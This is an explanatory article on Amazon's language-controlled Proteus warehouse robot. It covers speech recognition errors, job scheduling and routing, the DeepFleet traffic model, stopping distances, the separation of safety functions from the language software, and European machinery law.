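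A single success rate doesn't show which step went wrong. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025) therefore scored each step separately over 20 scenarios, with ten runs of each. The system interpreted the command correctly 93% of the time, passed it to the right part of the software 92% of the time and carried it out 95% of the time. The overall success rate was 96%, which is higher than the rate for any single step. That isn't possible if every step has to work, so the separate scores are more useful than the total.

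### If workers speak

Speech would add another source of mistakes before the language model processed the command. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition in robots, lists noise from factory machinery, overlapping voices and unfamiliar accents among the unsolved problems. Using several microphones together can help by picking out sound from one direction.

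*Talking to Robots* (2025) compared speech recognition models on recordings with different kinds of difficulty. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The models handled accents well when people read from a script, often with error rates below 10%. They did much worse with spontaneous speech and background noise, especially in combination, and a warehouse has both. When commands were very short, the models sometimes invented words. In the worst case, one model's error rate was 297%, or almost three errors for every word spoken.

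*PAREDA* (2026) separates the effects of noise and speed, using recordings of people discussing language research. With added white noise, the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper service rose from about 18% to 23% for Australian speakers and from about 10% to 15% for Indian speakers. Playing the recordings one and a half times faster raised error rates at least as much, to 26% for the Australian speakers. A worker rushing to load a truck may well talk fast. White noise is also simpler than the noise of a loading dock, which comes and goes and includes other people talking.

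Even a low error rate can be a problem for this kind of request. The sentence about the carts contains four numbers: two, 12, 7 and four. If each word had a 10% chance of being wrong, about a third of such sentences would have at least one wrong number. In practice, errors are more common on some words than others, and common numbers may be easier to recognize than technical terms. But a wrong number does more harm than most other errors. If the software transcribes "door 7" as "door 11", the result is a valid request for the wrong door, whereas transcribing "the" as "a" doesn't change the request.

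Typing avoids these problems, though workers can still make typing mistakes. If Amazon has chosen text for the first version, noise is a good enough reason. A spoken version would need the confirmation message even more, preferably on a screen, since a spoken reply could be hard to hear over the same noise.

### Choosing a job and steering the robot

In all the warehouse examples so far, language is used to decide what the robot should do, and other software moves it. In *LLM-Based Agentic Exploration for Robot Navigation & Manipulation with Skill Orchestration* (2026), the language model turned a shopping request into a list and chose the robot's direction at each junction, but it never set the robot's speed. Chae and colleagues likewise ran their model only when a new instruction arrived, and it took 1.7 to 3.0 seconds each time. That is fine for accepting a job, but a robot moving at 1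 meter per second would travel up to 3 meters in that time.

Language can also control movement more directly. In *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing*, the software turns a spoken command into an order to move or rotate, which is closer to remote control by voice. A worker who had to guide Proteus to door 7 this way would gain little over pushing the cart by hand.

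Nomagic, which makes warehouse picking robots, uses a more advanced form of direct control. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, reports that the company has installed a vision-language-action model at a Swiss online retailer. The model produces the robot's actions directly from camera images and written instructions. Nomagic used it for situations where its robots most often got stuck and needed a person, and says this roughly halved the number of interventions caused by the robots.

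Nomagic concedes that the model falls short of 99.9% success, so it runs the model inside its older software, which catches errors and enforces the safety rules. Markus Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, told Kahn that 80% accuracy is basically useless in a real warehouse, and that needing a person even once an hour can ruin the economics.

Such a model suits picking because the objects vary too much for anyone to write a rule for every box, bag and loose lid. Proteus has a more uniform task, since GoCarts all have much the same shape, and the original robot already gets under them using lidar and a planned curve. Replacing this method with a model that sometimes makes mistakes would add risk for little benefit. The robot would also be harder to supervise, because a worker can read a job record before it sets off but can't approve every turn of its wheels.

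Amazon may still combine the two approaches. Its 2025 description of the robotics team mentions vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, and "policies that drive robotic actions". The most likely use for a vision-language model in Proteus is grounding, which means matching a worker's words to physical objects. A worker might ask for "the cart next to the pillar", but no warehouse record would list a cart that way. A model that could match the phrase to a camera image might find the cart, and the robot could then drive there exactly as it does now.

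## How priority, route and timing are decided

After software turns a worker's request into a job record, the robot decides how much priority to give the job, which route to take and when to set off, according to Dresser. Amazon has not published how the new robot makes these decisions, but all three are old problems with standard solutions. An Amazon patent and the company's research on fleet traffic give some idea of its approach.

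### Priority

Task allocation means deciding which robot does which job, and in what order. The order matters even with one robot. Suppose a Proteus has three trips to make, each taking four minutes. Cart A's truck leaves in 10 minutes and cart B's in 5. A worker has also asked for a third cart, with no deadline. The robot could do the jobs in six different orders:

| Order | Cart B arrives (truck leaves at minute 5) | Cart A arrives (truck leaves at minute 10) | Request done |
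|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, request | Minute 4, on time | Minute 8, on time | Minute 12 |
| B, request, A | Minute 4, on time | Minute 12, 2 late | Minute 8 |
| A, B, request | Minute 8, 3 late | Minute 4, on time | Minute 12 |
| A, request, B | Minute 12, 7 late | Minute 4, on time | Minute 8 |
| Request, B, A | Minute 8, 3 late | Minute 12, 2 late | Minute 4 |
| Request, A, B | Minute 12, 7 late | Minute 8, on time | Minute 4 |

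Both carts reach their trucks on time only if the robot does B first, then A, then the request. Doing the job with the earliest deadline first produces this order. If one robot has all its jobs at the outset, this rule keeps the worst delay as short as possible, because swapping two neighboring jobs that are in the wrong order never makes the worst delay longer. After the swap, the more urgent job finishes sooner. The other job finishes when the urgent one used to, but its deadline is later, so it can't be as late as the urgent one was.

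Minimizing the worst delay is not always best. Suppose the worker's request has to go first, perhaps because the cart is blocking an exit. Taking the other two by deadline makes B three minutes late and A two minutes late. Taking A before B gets A to its truck on time but makes B seven minutes late. If the trucks leave exactly on schedule, taking A first is better, because B misses its truck either way. Going by deadline is better if the drivers can wait three minutes, since both carts then catch their trucks. The software therefore needs to know how strict each departure time is, as well as when each truck is due to leave.

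Under a strict deadline rule, a request with no deadline would keep waiting at a busy dock as new carts with deadlines arrived and went ahead of it. The worker would eventually give up and push the cart by hand. Schedulers usually prevent such long waits by raising a job's priority the longer it waits, or by giving every request a default deadline.

With several robots, the software also has to match robots to jobs. Suppose robot 1 is one minute from cart C and two minutes from cart D, while robot 2 is two minutes from C and six from D. If robot 1 goes to C, its nearest cart, robot 2 has to go to D, and the two robots drive empty for a total of seven minutes. If robot 1 goes to D and robot 2 goes to C, the total is four minutes.

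Ten robots can be matched to ten jobs in about 3.6 million ways. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds the best match without trying them all, but it gives each robot only one job. Planning a sequence of jobs for every robot, with deadlines, is much harder, so schedulers usually look for a good plan rather than the best one and recalculate it when something changes.

### Amazon's patent on assigning jobs

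*Battery charge state based mission assignment for autonomous mobile robots* (2025) is a patent for a system that does this kind of matching. The Daily Upside's *Amazon's Factory Robot Patent Could Fight Understaffing* identifies the application as Amazon's. The patent doesn't name Proteus, but it describes very similar work, in which robots carry unmotorized carts through areas where people walk.

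In the patent, a program called the "robot mission coordinator" runs on one or more servers. It collects each job's starting place, length and priority, and each robot's location, battery charge and current task. It can then score every pairing of a robot with a job. In one version, it gives each factor a weight and adds up the weights. The coordinator picks the pairing with the highest score, or one that passes a set threshold, and sends the robot its instructions.

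Battery charge matters because jobs range in length from about 30 feet (9 meters) to more than 1,000 feet (300 meters). A robot without enough charge for a long trip may still manage a short one before recharging. Atik, Chavan and colleagues likewise argue in *A Maintenance-Aware Approach for Sustainable Autonomous Mobile Robot Fleet Management* that a fleet has to coordinate its jobs with its charging.

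Because the weights are added together, an urgent job on the far side of the building can score lower than a trivial one nearby if distance counts for enough. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whose jobs wait, and the patent doesn't give Amazon's weights.

A robot could make these decisions alone only if it had the truck timetable, the list of waiting carts, and the positions and jobs of all the other robots. Robots can share out jobs themselves, and in one common method they bid for each job and the lowest bidder gets it. But they still have to exchange bids and work from the same records, or two of them may set off for the same cart. When Dresser says that "it" figures out the priority, "it" therefore probably includes software on a server, though in a building with only one Proteus, the robot could rank its own jobs if it had the timetable.

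### Route

The original Proteus chooses its own path, which a robot can do with little outside help. A robot's navigation software typically treats the map as a network of points joined by drivable stretches, each assigned a value such as travel time. A search method such as A* (pronounced "A-star") then finds the route with the lowest total. If a parked cart blocks an aisle, the robot marks that stretch as closed and searches again.

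When many robots each take their shortest path, the group as a whole can slow down. Suppose ten robots reach a junction together. The direct route is a narrow aisle that takes 60 seconds, and a longer route takes 75. Each route can admit one robot every 10 seconds. If all ten take the aisle, the first arrives after 60 seconds and the last after 150, for an average of 105. If four of them take the longer route, the average falls to 87 seconds and the last robot arrives after 110.

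The robots could achieve this without a central controller. If each one in turn could see both queues and took the quicker route, they would end up with the same split of six and four. But they need information about each other, which a robot can't get from its own sensors if the queue is around a corner.

Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots* describes an earlier model that supplied this kind of information to Amazon's grid robots. At the time, the software planned each robot's path without considering the others, because planning all the paths together would have taken too long. The model predicted the delay a robot would meet at each place on the floor over the next 60 seconds, in 10-second steps, so the path planners could route robots around the worst delays. In simulations, this raised the number of packages a sorting center could handle by 4.4%. The model also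 cut the error in travel-time estimates by 30% to 40% compared with Amazon's existing methods.

Congestion slows robots, but a deadlock stops them altogether. Two robots deadlock if they meet head-on in an aisle wide enough for only one, as do four robots at a crossing if each is waiting for the space that the next one occupies. Each robot has correctly stopped to avoid a collision, so none of them detects a fault. Warehouses can prevent some deadlocks with one-way aisles, or with software that reserves a stretch of floor for one robot at a time. Proteus could still get stuck behind something that doesn't use the reservation system, such as a person with a pallet jack.

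Researchers call the general problem multi-agent path finding. In prioritized planning, software plans the robots' routes one at a time, and each robot must avoid the routes already planned. This is fast, but an unlucky order can leave the last robot without a route. Conflict-based search instead starts with the best path for each robot and looks for the first collision. It then makes two copies of the plan, one in which the first robot must avoid that place at that moment and one in which the second robot must. It repeats this until it finds a plan without collisions. The basic method finds the best overall plan, but in the worst case, 20 collisions could produce about a million copies.

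According to *DeepFleet* (2025), an Amazon Robotics paper, such methods often work well with simplified robots but struggle with large fleets once they account for how real robots move. A loaded Proteus would be hard for them to handle because it can't stop or turn instantly.

The sensible design for Proteus is therefore a mixed one, in which the robot chooses its path and reacts to whatever is in front of it, while shared software warns it about traffic farther away. The mission-assignment patent fits this design because its coordinator estimates the path a robot will probably take, which would be unnecessary if the coordinator chose the path.

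### Timing

A robot can leave too early or too late. If it brings a cart to a dock door before there is space, it has to wait with the cart or put it down in someone's way. To choose a departure time, the software needs to account for when the cart will be full, when the drop-off place will be free, when the truck leaves and how long the trip will take. The latest safe start is the deadline minus both the trip time and a margin for delays.

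Trip time is the hardest of these to estimate accurately. The mission-assignment patent bases the estimate on the time to load and unload, the distance, and the robot's likely speed, which depends on the weight of the load and the width of the aisles. It also accounts for how often the robot will have to stop or pass something, and for areas where congestion has been common. Amazon has not published Proteus's speed, but at 1 meter per second, the patent's shortest trips would take about 9 seconds and a 1,000-foot trip about 5 minutes, not counting stops.

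Small errors in estimated trip times can make carts miss their trucks. In the example with three jobs, the best order gets cart B to its truck one minute early and cart A two minutes early. If each trip took five minutes instead of four, both carts would arrive just as their trucks were leaving. If trips took any longer, both would miss them. With a schedule based on average trip times, carts would arrive later than planned about half the time, so the scheduler needs to allow for slower trips than the average.

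Priority, route and timing also depend on each other. The best order depends on how long trips take, which depends on routes and traffic, and traffic depends on when other robots leave. Software therefore can't settle priority once and then move on to the route. In the patent, during a job, robots keep sending data and the coordinator can change assignments.

A robot can measure its own battery and progress, but it cannot sense that a truck is stuck on a motorway. If the truck will be 20 minutes late, the warehouse's systems will probably receive that information first, and the robot can do another job in the meantime. Timing, like priority, therefore belongs mostly with software that covers the whole site.

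### DeepFleet

Amazon's existing AI system for coordinating robots, DeepFleet, is an obvious candidate for the software behind the new Proteus. Amazon announced it on 30 June 2025 in a statement that Field Technologies Online reprinted as *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). In it, Amazon compares DeepFleet to smart traffic management for a congested city and says the system will coordinate robots across its fulfillment network and improve the fleet's travel time by 10%.

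DeepFleet is a foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on a broad task and then adapt to narrower ones. It learns by predicting robots' next movements from their recent ones, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. The training records give each robot's position, direction and destination, and whether it is carrying anything. At each step, a robot can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

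Amazon uses a trained model to predict robot traffic, even though the robots run its own software and could in principle be simulated. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time would take too much computing power, because the fleet already uses all the available time to optimize its plans. A trained model can estimate the traffic much faster. Amazon also hopes that a model that has learned how traffic flows will be useful for other tasks, as language models turned out to be.

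The *DeepFleet* paper compares four designs. Amazon tested them on seven days of records from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of the training data. Each model had to predict the robots' movements for the next 60 seconds:

| Model | Main input | Parameters | Training data, robot-hours | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | The area around each robot | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
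| Robot-floor | Each robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The floor as an image, one pixel per location | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | The floor as a network of connected locations | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between a robot's predicted and actual paths, after software has aligned the two in time as closely as it can. The congestion error is the percentage difference between the predicted and actual shares of time that robots lose to other robots. If robots lost 20% of their time this way, an error of 3.4% would mean a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%, and an overestimate of 186.6% would mean a prediction of about 57%.

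The robot-centric model did best on both measures. For each robot, it uses only the 30 nearest robots, the 100 nearest floor locations and the 100 nearest objects, so local information seems to be enough for most predictions. The robot-floor model predicted when robots would load and unload with less than half the robot-centric model's error. The image-floor model did badly, and its predicted robots sometimes jumped across the floor from one second to the next. The comparison is rough because the models differed in size and training data, but those differences don't explain the image-floor model's poor results, since it was the largest and had the second-most data.

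An error of 8.7 meters is far too large for steering a robot, but it matters less for forecasting traffic, because a model can misplace individual robots and still predict roughly the right amount of delay. The robot-centric model's congestion score suggests that it did this.

Amazon also trained the two most promising designs, robot-centric and graph-floor, at different sizes and found that both improved with larger models and more data. The team estimated that a graph-floor model with about a billion parameters should train on 6.6 million recorded episodes of floor traffic, which would take a few weeks on a small cluster of advanced chips.

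None of these results directly supports the 10% claim. The paper measures how well the models predict traffic, not how much time they save, and describes warehouse uses as still under development. Amazon Science states in its post that DeepFleet "can already help assign tasks" and route robots around congestion, with a 10% gain in efficiency. But at the end of the post, it says Amazon will first use the models to predict congestion and that assigning robots to jobs is a longer-term goal. The 10% may come from a trial that Amazon has not described. Amazon has given no baseline, number of sites or test period, so nobody outside the company can check the figure.

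### Whether DeepFleet covers Proteus

In its 2025 announcement, Amazon promised to make its "entire fleet of robots" smarter and later named Proteus as one of its robots, but it did not specifically say that Proteus would become smarter. The paper's data come from floors where robots carry shelves of stock and floors where robots with small conveyor belts sort packages. Both kinds of robot drive between fixed points on a grid and get their tasks from a central coordinator. Proteus works on open floors outside these grids.

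One outlet, Tech Times, connects the new Proteus to DeepFleet. *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push* (2026) describes the robot as built on a robotics foundation model and links to the DeepFleet announcement. But it describes that model as an AI trained to generalize across many robotic tasks, whereas Amazon describes DeepFleet as a system for managing traffic. Tech Times gives no other source for the connection, and Amazon's announcement of the new Proteus doesn't mention DeepFleet, so the article isn't good evidence that Proteus uses it.

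Amazon could probably adapt DeepFleet for Proteus. According to the paper, developers can easily add new kinds of objects to the robot-centric model, and people could be one of them. But the model's inputs include every robot's destination, and no database records where a worker is walking to. Amazon also has much less data on Proteus, which works at 25 sites, than on its hundreds of thousands of grid robots. A more modest use would be to predict traffic among Proteus robots alone and treat people as a source of random delay.

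### When requests conflict

Dresser called the new Proteus "your assistant for material movement". If a whole shift shares the robot, it can't give every worker's request top priority, and it also has to serve the building's plan.

The worker in the three-job example may want the request done immediately. That would make at least one of the trucks' carts late, while doing the request last would delay it by eight minutes. The software can calculate both delays before it accepts the job. It could reply, "Two carts for departing trucks come first. Yours will arrive in about 12 minutes." The worker could then wait, push the cart by hand or ask a supervisor to change the order.

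A worker's request should sometimes take priority over the software's schedule. Warehouse software may have no record of a leaking package or a cart in front of a fire exit, and a system that ranked jobs only by deadline would put both last. Workers therefore need a way to mark requests as urgent. But if nothing discourages them from using it, many will do so routinely, and the label will become much less useful. Amazon could let only certain roles use the label, or show workers which trucks their request would delay.

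Two workers' requests can also conflict. If they want different carts, the software only has to put the requests in order, but it can't send the same cart to two places. If it always followed the latest request, the first worker might wait at door 7 for a cart that has gone to door 9. The records may settle the conflict by showing which truck the cart's packages belong on. If not, the software should hold the cart where it is and tell both workers about the conflict. It should also recognize when two workers have asked for the same thing, or it may send a second robot to a cart that has already left.

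The robot may be in the middle of a job when an urgent request arrives. If it is driving empty, it can turn round. If it is carrying a cart, it would have to put the cart down first, possibly in an aisle that other robots need, so it will usually be better to finish the trip or send another robot.

Amazon hasn't disclosed who prevails in any of these cases. Its June 2026 announcement says only that an employee tells the robot what needs doing "and the robot takes care of the rest". If the system sets the priority, as Dresser said, a worker's request presumably doesn't automatically come first. The mission-assignment patent also suggests this, because it allows people to define jobs and software to generate them automatically, and the same coordinator can score both kinds. The patent doesn't specify who may set a job's priority.

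### Who decides what

In the table, "stated" means Amazon or one of its engineers has said the entry is true of that version of Proteus. "Inferred" means the entry is based on the patent, the other version or how similar systems work.

| Decision | Original Proteus | New Proteus |
|---|---|---|
| What needs moving | Warehouse software (stated) | Worker, for requests (stated); warehouse software, for routine jobs (inferred) |
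| Which job comes first | Warehouse software (inferred) | "It", meaning the robot or its system (stated); mostly warehouse software (inferred) |
| Which robot does the job | Warehouse software (inferred) | Warehouse software (inferred) |
| Which route to take | Robot (stated) | "It" (stated); the robot, with traffic information from warehouse software (inferred) |
| When to start | Warehouse software (inferred) | "It" (stated); mostly warehouse software (inferred) |
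| How to line up with the cart | Robot (stated) | Robot (inferred) |
| When to stop for a person or object | Robot (stated) | Robot (inferred) |
| Whose request prevails | Does not arise if workers can't give it jobs (inferred) | Warehouse software, with some way for people to override it (inferred) |

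## What the new Proteus carries, and how it moves among people

The original Proteus stays in the dock area, where it meets few closed doors or people standing in aisles, either of which can make even a well-planned job fail. Amazon wants the new version to leave the dock area and carry more kinds of load, so it would encounter people more often.

### The jobs Amazon names

In its June 2026 announcement, Amazon describes the new Proteus moving heavy carts long distances, handling containers as they arrive at a site, making transfers between workstations, and helping employees at fulfillment centers and delivery sites.

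The original Proteus already moves heavy carts across the building so that nobody has to push them. A person or the Cardinal arm has to fill each cart before the trip, and someone has to get the packages into the truck afterwards. Amazon has not said whether Proteus drives into trailers. A sloping metal plate usually bridges the gap between dock and trailer, and such a low robot probably has little clearance underneath, so people may well move the packages the last few meters.

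To carry containers as they arrive, Proteus would work at the other end of the process, where trucks bring goods in. Amazon doesn't define "container", which could mean a GoCart, a wheeled cage, a pallet or a plastic tote. Proteus could carry a cage much as it carries a cart, if the cage has enough room underneath. A standard pallet is too low for the robot to drive under, and a tote sits flat on the floor, so someone would have to put either one on a cart or stand first. A person or another machine also has to take the container off the truck. After Proteus delivers it, someone still has to open it, check the contents and store the goods.

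The idea of serving workstations dates back to at least 2022, when Vision Systems Design's *Amazon is Testing an Autonomous and Collaborative Robot* reported that Amazon's goal for the original Proteus was to bring carts directly to employees at their stations. Amazon also wrote that year of automating GoCart handling "throughout the network". The original has stayed in the dock area, so the new version's wider range is partly an old plan that Amazon has yet to carry out.

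When Proteus moves a container between workstations, one person would fill it at the first station and another would empty it at the next. The robot would need a free space at both ends, and Amazon has not said who keeps that space clear or who returns the empty containers. Another machine could do some of the loading. STARK, which Amazon first piloted in Barcelona, picks full totes from conveyors and places them on carts, and Amazon plans to expand it to 15 European sites by 2027. Proteus would be an obvious way to take those carts away, but Amazon has not announced that the two will work together.

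"Assisting employees" is too vague to count as a separate task and probably means carrying things on request. The mention of delivery sites, where drivers collect packages for the last part of the journey, is more specific. People there would presumably still sort the packages by route and load the vans. Bringing carts right up to the vans might require the robot to drive outdoors, on rough ground and in the rain.

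Any of these trips could involve a door or an elevator. Proteus has no arm to press a button or pull a handle, so doors would have to open automatically or respond to a signal from the robot. An elevator would also have to respond to the robot's signals and have enough capacity for the robot and its load, and the site would need a rule about whether people may ride with it. Amazon's announcement mentions neither doors nor elevators.

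Amazon expects employees to use the time they save to manage inventory flow and check quality. But much of the work right before and after each trip is loading and unloading, which Proteus can't do.

### Why the rest of the building is harder

Tom Brennan, president of the machine-vision company Artemis Vision, told Vision Systems Design that robots of this kind move more slowly than people for safety and stop when they detect an obstacle, which creates choke points. A person can push a stray box aside, but the robot has to wait for someone to move it. Brennan added that the aisles in most existing warehouses are too narrow for the robots, and that widening them may cost too much.

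He was speaking in 2022 about autonomous robots in general, and Amazon has since deployed the original Proteus. But that robot stays in one part of each building, where floor monitors keep its path clear. If the new version travels across a whole site, Amazon will need to monitor much more floor or build a robot that handles clutter better.

Narrow aisles make stops more likely and obstacles harder to avoid. Suppose a cart is 1 meter wide and the robot stops if anyone comes within half a meter of its sides. In a 2-meter aisle, nobody can walk past without stopping it. In a 3-meter aisle, the robot can keep half a meter from one side of the aisle and leave people a meter to walk in outside its stopping zone. Designers can shrink the zone in tight places, but then the robot has to slow down.

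Longer trips make arrival times less certain. Suppose Proteus drives at 1 meter per second and stops for 10 seconds every 50 meters to let someone cross. A 50-meter trip takes one minute and a 300-meter trip takes six. If the building is busy and the robot stops twice as often, the short trip takes 10 seconds longer but the long one takes a minute longer, which could make a cart miss its truck.

The layout can also change. Dock doors stay in place, but a new row of workstations or a temporary stack of pallets makes the robot's map less reliable.

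A new type of container changes the robot's outline and weight, and the container's legs may block some of the sensors. If the load sticks out beyond the robot, the stopping zone has to surround the load, because the load would hit someone first. Sensors on such a low robot can easily detect feet, but they could miss a shelf or a raised forklift arm at the height of the load. Amazon has not published where the sensors on either version point, so it isn't clear how serious these problems are.

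### How the original behaves near people

In a video Amazon released in 2022, the original Proteus projects a green beam as it drives. Mui writes that if a person steps into the beam, the robot waits for them to move and then continues. Hope (2022), in *Amazon Reveals Its First Fully Autonomous Warehouse Robot*, also describes the automatic halt and says the beam is in front of the robot.

The green beam is probably a warning, not the sensor. Most lidar uses infrared light, which people can't see, so the robot could presumably detect someone just as well with the beam off. The beam shows people where the robot is about to go, but someone standing just outside it may still be close enough to make the robot stop.

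Proteus also chirps when something is in front of it. Amazon says in its profile of the robot that the chirp means Proteus has detected people and will avoid them. Unlike the beam or the robot's "eyes", the chirp can reach someone facing away. It is less useful to a person wearing hearing protection, and people who hear several robots chirping all day may stop noticing. A silent robot may have no one in its way, or it may have failed to detect someone.

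According to Amazon's profile, the robot stops quickly when a cart, a chute, another robot or a person comes too close. Texas Instruments, the chip supplier, describes a "safety bubble" around the robot and adds that Proteus can change its path when a person approaches. The two accounts are consistent if the robot steers around people at a distance and stops when they come close, as many robots of this kind do. Neither company gives the size of the bubble.

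The video and the supplier's case study are promotional, so they are better evidence of how Amazon designed the robot to behave than of how reliably it behaves that way.

### Stopping in time

A protective stop is a halt that a safety sensor triggers when a person or object comes too close. It differs from an emergency stop, which a person usually triggers by pressing a button. After a protective stop, a robot can start moving again on its own once the way is clear, as the original Proteus does in the video.

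A robot can't stop instantly. It keeps moving at full speed while its sensors and computers react, and then the brakes slow it down. If *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its deceleration, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Amazon has not published these values for either version of Proteus, so the figures below are illustrative and assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. They compare firm braking, at 1 meter per second squared, with gentle braking at half that rate, which might suit a tall or loosely packed load.

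| Speed | Distance during reaction | Stopping distance, firm braking | Stopping distance, gentle braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.28 m | 0.40 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.80 m | 1.30 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.58 m | 2.70 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.60 m | 2.60 m | 4.60 m |

With firm braking, raising a robot's speed from 1 to 2 meters per second more than triples its stopping distance, because the distance covered while braking grows with the square of the speed. This is why such robots usually drive slowly near people, even though every trip then takes longer.

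The person may be moving too. At 1 meter per second with firm braking, the robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 meters per second covers about 2.1 meters in that time. To stop before they meet, the robot has to detect the person from about 2.9 meters away.

The robot may not get that much warning at a blind corner. If someone steps out half a meter in front of it, it will still be moving at almost 0.8 meters per second when it reaches them, possibly carrying 400 kg. To stop within half a meter, it would need to approach the corner at no more than about 0.74 meters per second. A better sensor wouldn't help if a rack blocks its view, so the robot has to slow down before the corner. A site with many aisles has more of these corners than an open dock.

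### Keeping the stop separate from the language software

Engineers normally keep the functions that prevent injuries separate from the rest of a robot's software. In a typical design, safety sensors send distances to a small, dedicated controller, which applies the brakes or cuts power to the motors if something is inside the stopping zone. The navigation software can command the motors to move, but it can't override the controller. The language software is even further removed, because it only creates the job.

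Speed is one reason for this separation. A language model can take seconds to interpret an instruction, while a robot near a person needs to start braking within a fraction of a second. A simple controller is also much easier to verify, because engineers can list and test the ways a distance check might fail, but not every sentence a worker might type. Keeping the two systems separate also lets Amazon replace the language model without proving again that the robot stops.

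If a worker types "door 7" and the software records door 17, Proteus takes the cart to the wrong door, and the packages may miss their truck. But the robot still stops if someone walks in front of it, because the safety controller doesn't use the destination.

A wrong destination can still be dangerous in other ways. The robot might leave a cart in front of a fire exit, or head for an open dock door with no truck behind it. The floor ends in a drop there, which a sensor designed to detect objects may not detect. Designers therefore also need to set fixed limits on where the robot may go that no typed request can change.

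Some evidence suggests that the original Proteus has separate safety hardware. Texas Instruments reports that its processors in the robot include a "safety island", which runs hardware diagnostics and can trigger a shutdown if it detects a fault. The robot also uses several kinds of sensors, so if one kind misses a person, another may still detect them. According to The Robot Report, Amazon engineer John Enright said in his 2022 video that this "diverse and redundant" sensing allows Amazon to guarantee certain behavior.

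According to Texas Instruments, the original is also certified to safety integrity level 2 (SIL 2), on a scale of 1 to 4. For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 2 means an expected rate of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At that limit, a Proteus working 20 hours a day, or 7,300 hours a year, would have a dangerous failure about once in 137 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about seven a year. Most of these would probably injure nobody, since a person would also have to be in the robot's way at the time.

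The company doesn't say which of the robot's functions meet this level or who certified them. It mentions SIL 3 only as the highest level that the diagnostics in its chips can support, and the robot itself has the lower rating.

Amazon has not confirmed that the new Proteus keeps its safety functions separate from its language software. In the June 2026 announcement, Amazon says only that it designed the system to "help support site safety", and the Texas Instruments case study is almost two years older and doesn't cover a language interface. Separation is still by far the most likely design, because it is normal engineering practice and European law would make combining the two difficult.

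### The law in Europe from January 2027

ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, including both AGVs and AMRs. It covers areas including braking, detecting people and preparing the building. Following it is voluntary. But according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the technical detail behind EU machinery law comes mainly from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write to fit the law. A machine that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Amazon has not said which standards the new Proteus will follow.

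The legal requirements are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The EU first printed the date as 14 January, then corrected it. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists two amendments up to late July 2026, neither of which changed the start date. The first, in 2024, added procedures for emergencies, and the second, in July 2026, dealt with AI.

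Amazon plans to deploy the robot in the first half of 2027, and the new law applies from 20 January of that year. The law treats a company that builds machines for its own use as their manufacturer, so Amazon has to assess the risks, prepare the technical documents and put a CE mark on the robot to show that it complies. The law exempts machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but a trial on a working warehouse floor would probably not qualify.

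Proteus fits the Regulation's definition of "autonomous mobile machinery", which covers mobile machines that can perform their essential safety functions without an operator being constantly involved. The right-hand column below is an inference about what the main rules for such machines would mean for the new version.

| Requirement | Likely meaning for the new Proteus |
|---|---|
| Work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both | Detection, because the robot shares the floor with people |
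| Perform safety functions itself, even when someone sends orders remotely | The robot must stop for people whatever a worker has typed |
| Have instructions that specify travel areas, working areas and danger zones | Amazon has to turn "anywhere" into defined areas |
| Avoid hitting people or machines on the way to an automatic charger | The safety functions must also work when the robot backs into a charging dock |
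| Where relevant, allow remote supervision | A supervisor must receive alerts and be able to stop the robot, and the robot can't operate if this function is off |

The rules on controls may also affect the language interface. If one control can trigger several different actions, it must clearly display the action it will perform and, where necessary, require confirmation. A text box can trigger many actions, so if it counts as a control under the Regulation, asking the worker to confirm the job could be a legal requirement as well as a sensible precaution.

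Under the Regulation, a supervisor may start a robot remotely only if they can see its movements and working area, directly or by other means such as a camera. A typed request probably doesn't count as a remote start, because the Regulation treats supervision as a separate function and lets automatic machines start without human intervention if this creates no hazard. If it did count, workers couldn't call a robot from the other side of the building without a view of it. Restarting a halted robot by text would be much closer to what the rule restricts.

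The law lists safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the high-risk products that need an outside assessment. Texas Instruments mentions object detection and classification in Proteus, but it doesn't say whether the robot needs a learned model to stop for people.

A language model that only interprets requests would probably avoid this stricter treatment. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that AI intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience doesn't perform a safety function under the EU's AI Act. But the Act also defines any component whose failure endangers people as a safety component. Amazon could therefore rely on this explanation only if a misunderstood request can't cause danger, which gives it a legal reason to keep the stop separate from the language model.

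The same amendment requires the European Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. If Amazon keeps to its schedule, the first new Proteus robots in Europe could start work more than a year before those requirements take effect.

### What differs in Britain

Amazon presented the robot in England, but the new Regulation doesn't automatically apply in Great Britain. The main machinery law there is the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which implemented the EU directive that the new Regulation replaces. The 2008 rules cover mobile machines, controls and stopping, but have no separate requirements for autonomous mobile machinery.

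British employers also have a duty to provide safe work equipment, so Amazon would still have to deal with the risk of a robot hitting someone. Unlike Great Britain, Northern Ireland follows EU rules for many goods, including machinery. Amazon would probably build one version to the stricter EU requirements and use it in both Britain and the EU, since a separate British design would save little.

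### Injuries and incidents

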